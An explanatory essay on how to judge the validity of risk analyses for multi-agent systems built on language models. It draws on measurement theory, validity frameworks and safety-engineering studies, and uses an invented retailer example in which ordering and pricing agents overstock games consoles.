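# Validity of risk analysis for multi-agent systems built on large language models

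## What are these systems, and why is ordinary software testing not enough?

Organisations have begun to run groups of AI agents built on large language models, and they want to know how these groups can fail and how often. Risk analysis is the step in risk management that estimates how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Its methods include simulations, benchmarks, deliberate attacks, the study of logs and trial deployments, but it is not obvious that any of them measures what its users think it measures. This is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of an assessment's results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) made validity the central concept for this kind of work. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report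 with the support of the Australian government.

### Agents, groups of agents and who controls them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. By itself it only produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The agent works in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query or a purchasing system, observes the result and starts again. In an LLM workflow, by contrast, a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model only fills them in. People use agents because they can change their approach when a step fails, but this flexibility also makes their behavior harder to predict.

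A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another. They may do this through messages, structured calls from one program to another, or files that one agent writes and another reads. Two copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own history of instructions and observations.

In a governed environment, one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier report, calls this "singular governance" to distinguish it from environments where several organisations run agents under shared rules and from the open internet. An organisation can easily lose this control. For example, if a company builds a service agent for human customers and one customer sends an agent instead, the system then includes an agent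 that the company does not control.

For its follow-up report, the Gradient Institute team consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that start several worker agents for parts of a task. Elsewhere, agents tend to interact by accident, through shared documents or calendars. Records of real failures are also scarce, partly because companies want to protect their reputations, so analysts have to rely on tests more than they would like.

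### A warehouse full of consoles

This section and those that follow use one example, slightly adapted from the 2025 report. A retailer runs three agents. The forecasting agent predicts demand, the ordering agent buys stock, and the pricing agent sets prices to maximise profit margins. Retro games consoles become a craze on TikTok. The forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand and sends its forecast to the other two agents simultaneously. The ordering agent places massive orders based on expected demand at the current price. Using the same forecast, the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, so a $100 console now costs $350. Customers lose interest just as the deliveries arrive, leaving the retailer with a warehouse full of consoles that nobody buys at the new price.

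The case is invented. It is useful because no agent in it malfunctions, at least by the standard of its own task. Reid and colleagues file it under deficient theory of mind, one of six failure modes they single out for governed environments:

- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes an error, the next accepts it as sound input, and the damage grows along the chain.
- In an inter-agent communication failure, a message loses information on the way or means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.
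- In monoculture collapse, agents built on the same or similar models go wrong on the same inputs, so that having several of them gives little protection.
- Conformity bias leads agents to adopt and reinforce each other's errors until the whole group agrees on a claim that none of them had good grounds for.
- Deficient theory of mind means that an agent acts on wrong assumptions, or none, about what other agents know, aim at or will do next.
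- In mixed motive dynamics, each agent pursues its own target sensibly and the combined result is bad for the organisation.

These categories overlap. The consoles example would fit almost as well under mixed motive dynamics, because the pricing agent maximises margins while the ordering agent tries to increase volume. The list is not settled either. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues treat monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives as risk factors, meaning conditions that make a failure more likely, and theory of mind as a mechanism behind communication failures. The change is reasonable, because a firm can run five copies of one model for years without trouble. But anyone who compares failure counts across studies should check which list each study used.

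### From failure mode to risk

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail. A risk is a failure mode together with its likelihood and the severity of its consequences. For example, the ordering and pricing agents may respond to the same forecast without regard to each other, which is a failure mode. A description of the risk would add that this happens in, say, one demand surge out of fifty and costs two million dollars each time.

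ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines on risk management, divides the work into three steps. Risk identification means finding what could happen, and for the retailer it produces the sentence about the two agents. Risk analysis means measuring what one can about likelihood and impact, and it should produce the two numbers. Risk evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment, which only the retailer can do because it depends on how much loss the business can bear.

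AI researchers usually use "evaluation" to mean a technical assessment of what a model can do, often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. In ISO terms, that is at best part of risk analysis, not risk evaluation. A manager who hears that a system has "passed evaluation" may therefore wrongly conclude that someone has judged its risks acceptable.

The 2025 report covers risk identification and analysis and leaves evaluation to the organisation. Its analysis mostly deals with likelihood, because it argues that severity depends too much on the particular deployment for general advice. That is reasonable, but users have to assess severity themselves to complete a risk estimate.

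### What a software test takes for granted

A software test runs a program on an input and checks whether the result is correct. Engineers call the part that checks the result the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, notes that a test is only as good as its oracle.

Suppose the retailer still used a conventional reordering program with a single rule: when stock falls below 50, order 200. A tester checks that a stock of 49 produces an order for 200 and a stock of 51 produces none, and is more or less done. This works because the tester knows the correct output, the program behaves the same way every time, and the possible inputs fall into a few classes. The tester also relies on the program behaving as it did in the test once it is connected to the rest of the shop. None of these conditions holds when the three agents replace the program.

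Testing requires a way to judge whether output is correct, but nobody can write down the right order for the ordering agent alone, because it depends on a decision the pricing agent is making at the same moment. The ordering agent should buy perhaps four times the usual number of consoles at the old price, but hardly any at $350. The obvious check is whether the order matches the forecast, and the disastrous order passes it. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a wrong oracle (the standard used to judge output) can overlook a defect or reject acceptable behaviour.

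A single agent already poses a milder form of the problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can have many acceptable answers. The retailer could avoid some of this difficulty by checking an outcome of the whole system, such as the value of unsold stock after three months, which would be a much better oracle. But unsold stock depends on how customers react to prices, so the test would need a model of the customers, and its results could be no more reliable than that model.

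Ordinary testing also relies on repeatable behaviour, which these systems lack. Software normally picks a language model's words partly at random, so from identical inputs the pricing agent might raise the price by 250% in one run and by 20% in another. Conventional software also has "flaky" tests, which pass and fail without any change to the program, but programmers treat those as a nuisance to be fixed, whereas in an agent the variation is normal. A passing test therefore shows only one of many possible results. If the agents overfill the warehouse in one surge out of fifty, a single test run will miss the problem 98 times in 100. When a test fails, Huo and colleagues point out, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, an unlucky sample or some quirk of the environment.

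The old program's inputs were easy to list because it read only one number. The agents read news of trends, sales histories, each other's messages and the record of their own earlier actions. Nearly all of this is free text, and small changes of wording can alter what the agents do. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much they have covered, for example by the share of the program's branches that the tests run through. That measure is of little use here, since the tests could run every line of code around the model and exercise only a small fraction of what the model might decide. According to Huo and colleagues, no widely accepted standard exists for when a set of agent tests is sufficient, and practitioners rely on judgement for each project.

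Conventional risk management also requires an assessor to approve a complete list of activities. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because the people who would have to authorise them cannot characterise what they would be authorising. The usual remedy is to restrict what the agents may do. If the retailer capped price rises at 10%, there would be fewer situations worth testing and the consoles would probably sell. But the pricing agent could no longer respond to a real craze, which may have been the reason for installing it.

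Engineers also expect parts to keep their tested properties when combined. They have never relied on this blindly, which is why integration tests exist, but a fixed interface between two conventional programs limits what can go wrong between them. The 2025 report states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". In the retailer's case, each agent could pass every test of its own job. If the forecast is sound, the order is right for the old price, and the new price might well be right for a small stock. The loss comes entirely from the combination, so it can't be detected by testing any one agent.

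This failure does not require a language model. Two conventional programs, one ordering in proportion to the forecast and one raising prices in proportion to it, would fill the same warehouse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the summary of the follow-up report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, acknowledges that none of the failure modes is entirely new. But the failure is harder to find when the programs are language model agents. An engineer who thought to look could read the code of the two conventional programs and work out the result on paper. The agents have no fixed rule to read, and the result may change from one run to the next or after a small edit to an instruction.

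### What ordinary tests can still do

Much of an agent system is ordinary software, and ordinary tests work on it. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 137 of them (87.3%). They consider these tests useful because many agent failures still begin as plain bugs, such as a program misreading an argument or a file operation returning the wrong result. Tests of the agents' behaviour were rarer. Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests for hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, or for similar attacks. These figures show which tests exist in the projects' files, not whether the tests catch anything.

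For the retailer, three kinds of check would be worth having on any view:

- A unit test, which examines one small piece of code in isolation, can confirm that the purchasing tool orders 400 consoles when an agent asks for 400, and not 4,000.
- A permission test can confirm that the pricing agent has no access to the purchasing system and that an order above a set value stops until a person approves it.
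- A format test can confirm that messages between agents contain the required fields.

A format test can also help catch missing information. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange structured records instead of free text, so that a missing item shows up as an empty field and the receiving agent stops to ask for it. If the forecast had to state the price at which it holds, the retailer's software could compare that price with the new one and halt the order, but this check would not show whether the forecast was good.

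Engineers can also make tests repeatable by replacing the model's replies with fixed ones. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a method that does this, records the steps the agent takes and checks them automatically. A developer can then rerun the same test after every change, as with any other program. Such a test shows what the surrounding software does when the pricing agent asks for a 250% rise, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will ask for one, which a risk analysis must include.

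### Where the question of validity comes from

When a test result is a sample of behaviour under chosen conditions, any conclusion about the deployed system depends on an argument from that sample. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why a good argument is hard to make for LLM agents.

The field has no scientifically grounded standards for assessing a general-purpose system as a whole, and existing benchmarks are narrow. The same team still listed standards for evaluating multi-agent systems as an open problem in August 2026. Researchers also understand little of how the models work internally, so analysts must rely mostly on an LLM agent's observed behaviour. They lack the kind of theory that lets an engineer predict how a steel beam will behave under an untested load.

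The remaining reason is that experience with people is a misleading guide to language models. An employer can expect an excellent physicist to be competent at mathematics, but a language model that excels at one task may lack a closely related skill. In another of the report's invented cases, an agent that accurately predicts seasonal trends misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K" and triggers a wave of unnecessary purchases. The report still recommends that organisations borrow permissions and approval rules from staff management. That seems consistent, since a spending limit works even if nobody understands how the spender thinks.

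*Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) covers only one organisation's agents and how they deal with each other. It puts unreliability ahead of deliberate deception, which the authors judged the smaller practical problem in 2025. On its web page for the report, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that the six failure modes "result from a lack of validity". This is a mistake, because validity is a property of the assessment, and the agents would fail in the same ways whether or not anyone had assessed them. The authors ask practitioners to check each assessment against five types of validity and to build up evidence in stages, from simulation to monitored deployment.

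## What does it mean for an assessment to be valid?

An assessment can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Measurement theory therefore separates validity from reliability, which is the consistency of repeated measurements. Psychologists and educational researchers developed most of this theory for tests of people, and they still disagree about parts of it.

### Perfectly consistent and wrong

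Suppose the retailer wants to know how often its ordering and pricing agents fail to coordinate. An engineer collects 100 runs, each a complete execution of the system from a fixed starting point, and writes a program that reads the agents' messages and counts a run as coordinated if both agents accept the forecast and neither objects. The program labels 96 runs as coordinated and 4 as failures. When a colleague repeats the analysis on another machine, the program gives every run the same label, so it is perfectly reliable.

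An accountant then checks the purchasing records and finds 30 runs in which the agents bought stock that could not sell at the price they had set. Only one of these is among the 4 runs the program flagged as failures, so the program missed 29 real failures and raised 3 false alarms. Collecting more runs would not have helped, because the program would have kept making the same mistake.

The engineer's training may explain why nobody looked at the purchasing records first. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), computer scientists who evaluate AI models care mainly about robustness and reproducibility, while social scientists care more about whether a test measures the abstract concept it is named after.

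Consistency still matters, since a measure that gave a different answer each time could not closely track anything else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. Comparing the program's first and second results falls at the reliability end of that scale. Comparing the program with the accountant, who never read the messages, falls near the validity end, and they disagree about 32 runs out of 100.

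### Five types of validity, applied to one test

Reid and colleagues take their five types of validity from *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a framework for judging claims about AI. To see how the types differ, suppose the retailer tests its agents in 1,000 simulated demand surges and records a harmful order whenever a run ends with more than $500,000 of unsold stock. This happens in 4 runs.

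| Type | General question | Question for the retailer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the assessment cover the relevant cases? | Do the surges include late deliveries, two crazes at once, or a forecast that reaches only one agent? |
| Criterion validity | Does the result agree with or predict an accepted standard or a real outcome? | Do versions of the system that fail more often in simulation also leave more unsold stock in the real warehouse? |
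| Construct validity | Does the measure reflect the abstract property it is named after? | If the retailer calls the result a coordination score, could a very cautious ordering agent earn a good score without coordinating at all? |
| External validity | Do the findings hold in other settings? | Do real customers react to a $350 console as the simulated ones do? |
| Consequential validity | Has anyone considered the effects of interpreting and using the result? | What happens if managers stop reviewing orders because of the score, and the score is wrong? |

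How much each type matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract property that can't be observed directly. "The agents rarely leave more than $500,000 of unsold stock in surges like these" is about a criterion, and the test measures it directly. The retailer then mostly has to check whether it has covered enough kinds of surge and whether the simulation resembles the shop. "The agents coordinate well" is about a construct, and the same result of 4 failures supports it much less.

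Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra needs fairly little further evidence, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs far more. A test that fails to support the broad claim may still be good evidence for the narrow one, so an analyst can often make a weak assessment valid by claiming less.

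The last row of the table covers two slightly different meanings. Reid and colleagues mainly ask what damage follows if the assumptions behind a test are false. Salaudeen and colleagues also include harm from a test that works, such as when a popular mathematics benchmark draws research away from other kinds of reasoning.

### Evidence about a property that nobody can observe

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should establish about a test before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl, who worked on the problem, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to validate a test when no accepted standard exists to check it against.

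They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The psychologist then finds that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this whole pattern better than ambition does.

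Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observable facts a nomological network. The network gives the construct its meaning, and it can eventually correct the observations that people started with. For example, people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. Once the readings were found to fit melting points and gas pressures far better than touch did, people stopped using touch to check thermometers.

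A coordination score for the retailer's agents should show a similar pattern, falling if an engineer stops the pricing agent from seeing orders and staying the same if the engineer only tells both agents to be more polite. The message-counting program would probably fail both tests. There is little established theory to supply further predictions. Salaudeen and colleagues say that efforts toward valid evaluation lack an explicit nomological network for AI constructs.

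Campbell and Fiske showed how easily researchers can fool themselves without such checks. They wanted convergent evidence, meaning that different methods agree about the same property, and discriminant evidence, meaning that measures of different properties do not agree too well. One of their cases is a study from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive and also took a word-association test for the same traits. Within the peer ratings, different traits correlated at between 0.63 and 0.78. The same trait measured by the two methods correlated at between 0.10 and 0.16. The ratings evidently reflected how the children rated each other in general much more than they reflected any particular trait. (The word-association test was itself unreliable, which accounts for part of the poor agreement.)

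The same thing could easily happen with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the logs of other models. If one judge's ratings of the agents' coordination, clarity and helpfulness rise and fall together, the retailer learns little from them until it compares them with other evidence, such as the purchasing records.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick sorted the ways a measure can go wrong into two groups: construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the property it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than that property affects the score. The message-counting program has both problems, since it ignores prices and quantities and rewards agreeable language. Messick also argued that all evidence about content, criteria and consequences bears on what a score means, and he recognized only one kind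 of validity, construct validity, with several aspects.

Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007) objected to this unified view, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely agree with them. A result that reliably predicts another that people care about can be useful even when nobody can say what construct underlies it. For example, a retailer that only wants to avoid unsold stock might never need a theory of coordination. This is a good argument for measuring the loss directly wherever possible, but it is weaker when the system changes. A correlation observed with last year's model may not hold for this year's, and Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out that test users must often predict behavior in situations where no one has measured the correlation.

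### Taking "coordination" through four levels

Before anyone can test whether a score measures coordination, someone has to say what coordination is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who had similar trouble with concepts such as democracy. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by the word. For coordination this includes sharing information, avoiding duplicate work, reaching agreement and producing a good joint result.
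2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe. The retailer might decide that two agents coordinate to the extent that each agent's decision still makes sense given the other's. The observable sign is the gap between the number of units ordered and the number customers would buy at the chosen price.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces a result. Here it could be a program that reads the order and the price from the retailer's systems, estimates sales at that price from past data, and marks a run as uncoordinated if the gap exceeds 20% of the order.
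4. The measurements are what comes out. If the agents order 400 consoles and customers would buy only 20 at $350, the gap is 380 units, or 95% of the order, and the program marks the run as uncoordinated.

Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often go straight from the first level to the third. The engineer who counted agreeable messages did this by associating coordination with agreement, which was easy to count, without writing down a definition that others could have challenged.

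Separating the levels lets people see what kind of mistake they have made. Suppose the agents set an absurd price and order nothing. The gap is zero, so the program reports perfect coordination. This is a problem with the definition, and the retailer's buyers can argue about it without reading code. If the program reads a price in the wrong currency, the definition may be fine and an engineer has to fix the instrument. Wallach and colleagues call this checking stage interrogation, and they expect it to lead people to revise earlier levels.

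*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework beyond defining the concept to specifying what amount is being measured, in which instances and from what population. For example, the retailer might want to know the share of next year's demand surges in which decisions are uncoordinated. If it estimates that share from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, the estimate will be much too high. The same runs could still help identify possible failures.

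### Kane's chain from a score to a decision

Suppose the retailer now makes the full risk claim, based on its 1,000 simulated surges, that fewer than one real surge in 100 will end in a harmful order, so the agents can buy stock without human approval. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) provides a method for examining such a claim. The analyst writes down every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then evaluates whether each one is plausible. The four inferences are called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

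Scoring, one of Kane's inferences, goes from what happened in a run to the label the run receives. The retailer assumes that its program correctly identifies all runs with more than $500,000 of unsold stock. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer, lists evidence for this step, such as tests of the scoring rules and the training of raters. Suppose an engineer finds that the program ignores goods still on trucks when a run ends, and so misses half of all harmful orders. The true rate would then be about 0.8%, twice the observed rate of 0.4%.

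Generalisation is the inference from the runs the retailer scored to all the runs the same test could have produced. It depends on the sampling plan and the number of runs. If the 1,000 surges are independent draws, 4 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.9%, which is just within the claimed limit. The scoring error doubles that upper bound to about 1.8%, so the claim is no longer supported. The claim would also be unsupported if the engineer had repeated ten surges 100 times each, because the results would then be weak evidence about any other surge.

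Extrapolation is the inference from results in the simulation to what would happen in the real shop. The retailer has to assume that simulated customers, suppliers and crazes resemble real ones closely enough, and more simulated runs cannot support that assumption. The retailer needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as a comparison between simulated and actual sales after past price rises, or results from a small trial with real orders.

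The decision needs its own argument. Suppose the rate is 0.4%, the retailer faces 40 surges a year, and a harmful order costs $2 million on average. The expected loss is then $320,000 a year. If a person could review orders for $100,000 a year and prevent most of that loss, removing the review would be a mistake, even though every earlier step was correct.

Kane's approach is useful partly because it directs effort to the weakest inference. A team that doubts its simulated customers are realistic should not spend its remaining budget on another 10,000 runs with them. Errors can also accumulate from step to step, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes a three-layer model for computing how they compound when automated pipelines evaluate AI agents. But Kane's approach does not specify how plausible an inference has to be. An analyst can write out the chain of inferences, support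 the easy ones well and pass quickly over extrapolation, so someone else should examine it.

### Is it the test that is valid, or the interpretation?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", although people commonly speak of "a valid test". Messick and Kane took the same view, which also appears in the US professional standards for educational and psychological testing. Shepard (2016) quotes the standards' definition of validity at the start of *Evaluating test validity*.

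Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) disagreed, holding that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer responds to temperature whether or not anyone has gathered evidence that it does, and it does not become less valid when someone draws an unsound conclusion from it. Their definition also excludes measures that merely correlate with the attribute, such as the warehouse's electricity bill, which may rise with unsold stock. Kane's method, by contrast, can support almost any conclusion from almost any evidence, so it is hard to see what makes it specific to measurement.

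The other side argues that one result can support some conclusions and not others. For example, four harmful orders in 1,000 simulated surges may be good evidence of how the system behaves in that simulation but poor evidence of how it will behave next Christmas. Calling the test simply valid or invalid would make this difference hard to express.

The second view fits risk claims better. How often the agents place a harmful order depends on customers, suppliers and the state of the warehouse, so the failure rate is not an attribute of the agents alone. But Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition is still a demanding test of the scoring step. An engineer can deliberately make coordination worse and see whether the score falls, which is more convincing than another correlation.

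### Do consequences belong in validity?

Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns. One is whether a score means what people say it means, and the other is whether they should use it for a given purpose. Each needs a different kind of evidence. If a retailer's test greatly overstates the risk its agents pose and happens to prevent a loss, the good outcome does not make the measurement more accurate. An accurate test can also have bad effects.

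Messick partly answered this by separating bad consequences that arise because a test is invalid from those that follow from accurate results, which he regarded as a matter of social policy. He also rejected "consequential validity" as a separate type of validity, although Reid and colleagues and Salaudeen and colleagues both now include the term in their lists. His best argument for considering consequences is that using a score can change its meaning. For example, if the retailer pays engineers a bonus for reducing unsold stock, they might instruct the ordering agent to buy less. The score would then improve while customers found empty shelves, because a number that had given some indication of how well the system worked would now mostly reflect how little it buys.

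Cizek could fairly reply that this is new evidence about what the score means. Much of the dispute is about how to classify the same work. Risk analysts have a practical reason to prefer Cizek's separation, because ISO 31000 already assigns the question of acceptability to a different step and often to different people. But the separation could leave nobody responsible for the consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If such a benchmark does not capture the risk, developers may escape obligations they should have, or take on ones they should not.

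### Do tools made for people work on language models?

This theory arguably applies to software as well as people, because the logical problem is the same. Analysts see behavior and want to draw conclusions about something they cannot see, and they can do this without assuming that a model has a mind. Messick extended the principles to attributes of groups, objects and institutions, and gave group solidarity as one example. Wallach and colleagues argue for borrowing the social sciences' way of reasoning about measurement, but warn against simply giving machines competency tests designed for humans.

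The statistical methods are harder to transfer. Psychologists use latent factor models to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted such a model to a large set of benchmark results from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor, which appeared to represent mostly the size of the language models. The method didn't account for size because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns then built a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It fitted the data better than the factor model and predicted results on new benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

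The tools can be repaired, but someone has to notice that they are flawed, and a good theory does not guarantee that anyone will. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) concerns an instrument in which one model judges others on nine cognitive dimensions. It treats whether those dimensions are sound and how well the instrument performs as separate questions. Psychology is not always a good model to follow either. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers carry out the checks Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures of people is therefore unknown.

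Campbell and Fiske's correlations come from comparing many people, but the retailer has only one multi-agent system. It can compare repeated runs of that system, although these may differ only by chance, or it can build variants with different models, instructions and connections between the agents. The variants differ in more useful ways but cost more, and the retailer has to argue that what it learns from them applies to the version it plans to deploy.

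## How do safety engineers judge whether a risk analysis is valid?

Safety engineers also tend to have only one system to study, and the failure that worries them most has often never happened. They have quantified the risk of such failures since the 1960s, when engineers on the Minuteman missile and the Boeing 747 used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures. Engineers now call this quantitative risk analysis (QRA). Several industries use it in design, licensing and operation, but Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found comparatively little academic research on whether it is valid.

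### What a risk analysis has to contain

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave a widely used definition of risk in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The answers for each possible accident form a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can then have the same risk.

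The retailer's list might include these three scenarios:

| Scenario | Likelihood per demand surge | Loss | Likelihood × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pricing agent sets a price slightly too high for a week | 1 in 5 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| The agents fill the warehouse with consoles that nobody buys | 1 in 250 | $2 million | $8,000 |
| The ordering agent commits the retailer to a contract it cannot pay for | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 |

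Someone who knew only the likelihoods would fix the pricing error first, although it has the lowest expected loss. The warehouse risk has the highest expected loss, but only the contract risk would put the company out of business.

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report mostly covers only the first two questions and leaves severity to the organisation. But the ordering agent chooses the size of the order, so severity depends partly on the agents' behaviour, which tests can measure. The retailer's simulation counted every run with more than $500,000 of unsold stock as one failure, so four losses of $600,000 would have given the same result as four of $20 million. Recording the loss in each run would add almost no work to the test.

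An analysis should also state how uncertain its numbers are. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) gives the example of a reactor leak with an estimated probability of one in a million per year and 95% confidence that the true figure is below one in 100,000.

### Is there a true probability to compare with?

*Reliability and validity of risk analysis* (Aven and Heide, 2009) examines whether risk analysis meets the scientific standards of reliability and validity. *Conclusions* (Aven, 2012), the last chapter of a book on the same question, treats the analysts and experts as part of the measuring instrument, along with their methods and procedures. An analysis is therefore unreliable if its result depends on who carried it out. Validity is how well the analysis measures what it set out to measure, so it depends on what a probability is.

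Suppose the retailer says that a surge has a 0.4% chance of ending in a harmful order. It may mean that 0.4% of a very long series of similar surges would end that way. A true value then exists, even if nobody knows it, and Aven and Heide's criterion is how close the estimate comes to it. Alternatively, 0.4% may be how strongly an analyst expects a harmful order in the next surge. A degree of belief has no true value, so the criterion is whether the number adequately describes the analyst's uncertainty.

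According to Rae and colleagues, Aven and Heide concluded that analyses based on long-run frequencies are unlikely to be accurate enough in practice. Aven and Heide were even more pessimistic about a mixed approach, in which the analyst assumes a true frequency and assigns degrees of belief to its possible values. Aven concluded in the book that risk assessments do not in general meet the criteria for reliability and validity, though some do under certain conditions, depending on their purpose.

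The degree-of-belief criterion is easier to meet, partly because even an analyst who knows nothing about agents can meet it by honestly reporting great uncertainty. *On the validation of risk analysis*, a reply to Aven and Heide, argues that the key to validation is the mental model an expert uses when assessing probabilities, especially for rare disasters. For the retailer, that would mean asking whether the analyst pictures the agents as three independent clerks or as three copies of one language model.

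A single claim about agents can involve both meanings of probability. The retailer can rerun its simulation many times, so the failure rate there is a frequency. Next Christmas happens once, with real customers and perhaps a newer model, so a probability for it is closer to a degree of belief. An analyst who applies the simulation's 0.4% to next Christmas is extrapolating, in Kane's sense, and should say so.

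### Checking an analysis against accidents

*Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) examines a method from the oil and gas industry and describes three practical checks that Goerlandt and colleagues also discuss. Analysts can compare the risk analysis with past accidents (a reality check) or with a parallel analysis of the same installation (a benchmark), or they can ask technical experts to examine it (peer review).

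A reality check provides little evidence about the probability of a very rare event. If an analysis predicts one accident in a million years, 40 years without an accident are almost no evidence that it is right. A plant whose true rate was one accident in a thousand years would have a 96% chance of no accidents in those 40 years. Rae and colleagues found a few studies that compared estimates with outcomes directly, but these necessarily dealt with frequent events, such as failures of a subsystem.

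Accident records are more useful for finding missing scenarios. Suokas and Pyy, whose work Rae and colleagues describe, compared hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years. They found significant gaps in the analyses. The analysts had been best at identifying physical failures and worst at identifying problems of management and design. A risk analysis might well miss the retailer's overfull warehouse, which is a problem of design.

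### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European project ASSURANCE ran a benchmark between 1998 and 2001 in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas and the University of Bologna. They had the same documents, one site visit and a long question-and-answer session. Each team used its own methods, and all seven also assessed the same eleven accident scenarios.

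Six teams estimated how often the arm that unloads ammonia trucks would rupture or disconnect, and their estimates ranged from once in 270 years to once in about 6.7 million years. Their highest estimate for a break in a certain 10-inch pipe was 20,000 times the lowest.

Much of the disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the question differently. One team considered 10 metres of that pipe, while others considered as much as 900. Some assumed that the pipe was in use for most or all of the year, and another assumed 20 hours. After the organisers fixed such assumptions and asked for new estimates, the spread for the pipe fell from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, the teams had initially gone straight from a vague background concept to a measurement.

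Common assumptions did not help in every scenario. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly one to two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100), but by their own figures it was larger in four of the eleven scenarios, with factors from 248 to 14,000. The spread was again largest for the truck arm. One team had divided this event into four causes, including a truck that moves by accident and a badly connected flange. It found data only for mechanical rupture and had to guess the rest, and the guesses dominated its result. Without this team, the spread would have been a factor of 40. But the team was not necessarily wrong. The others may have agreed more closely because they gave less weight to causes for which no data could be found.

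The teams also disagreed about severity. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke and the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one team assumed damage to 40% of the roof. Their estimates of the distance at which the gas would still be concentrated enough to kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

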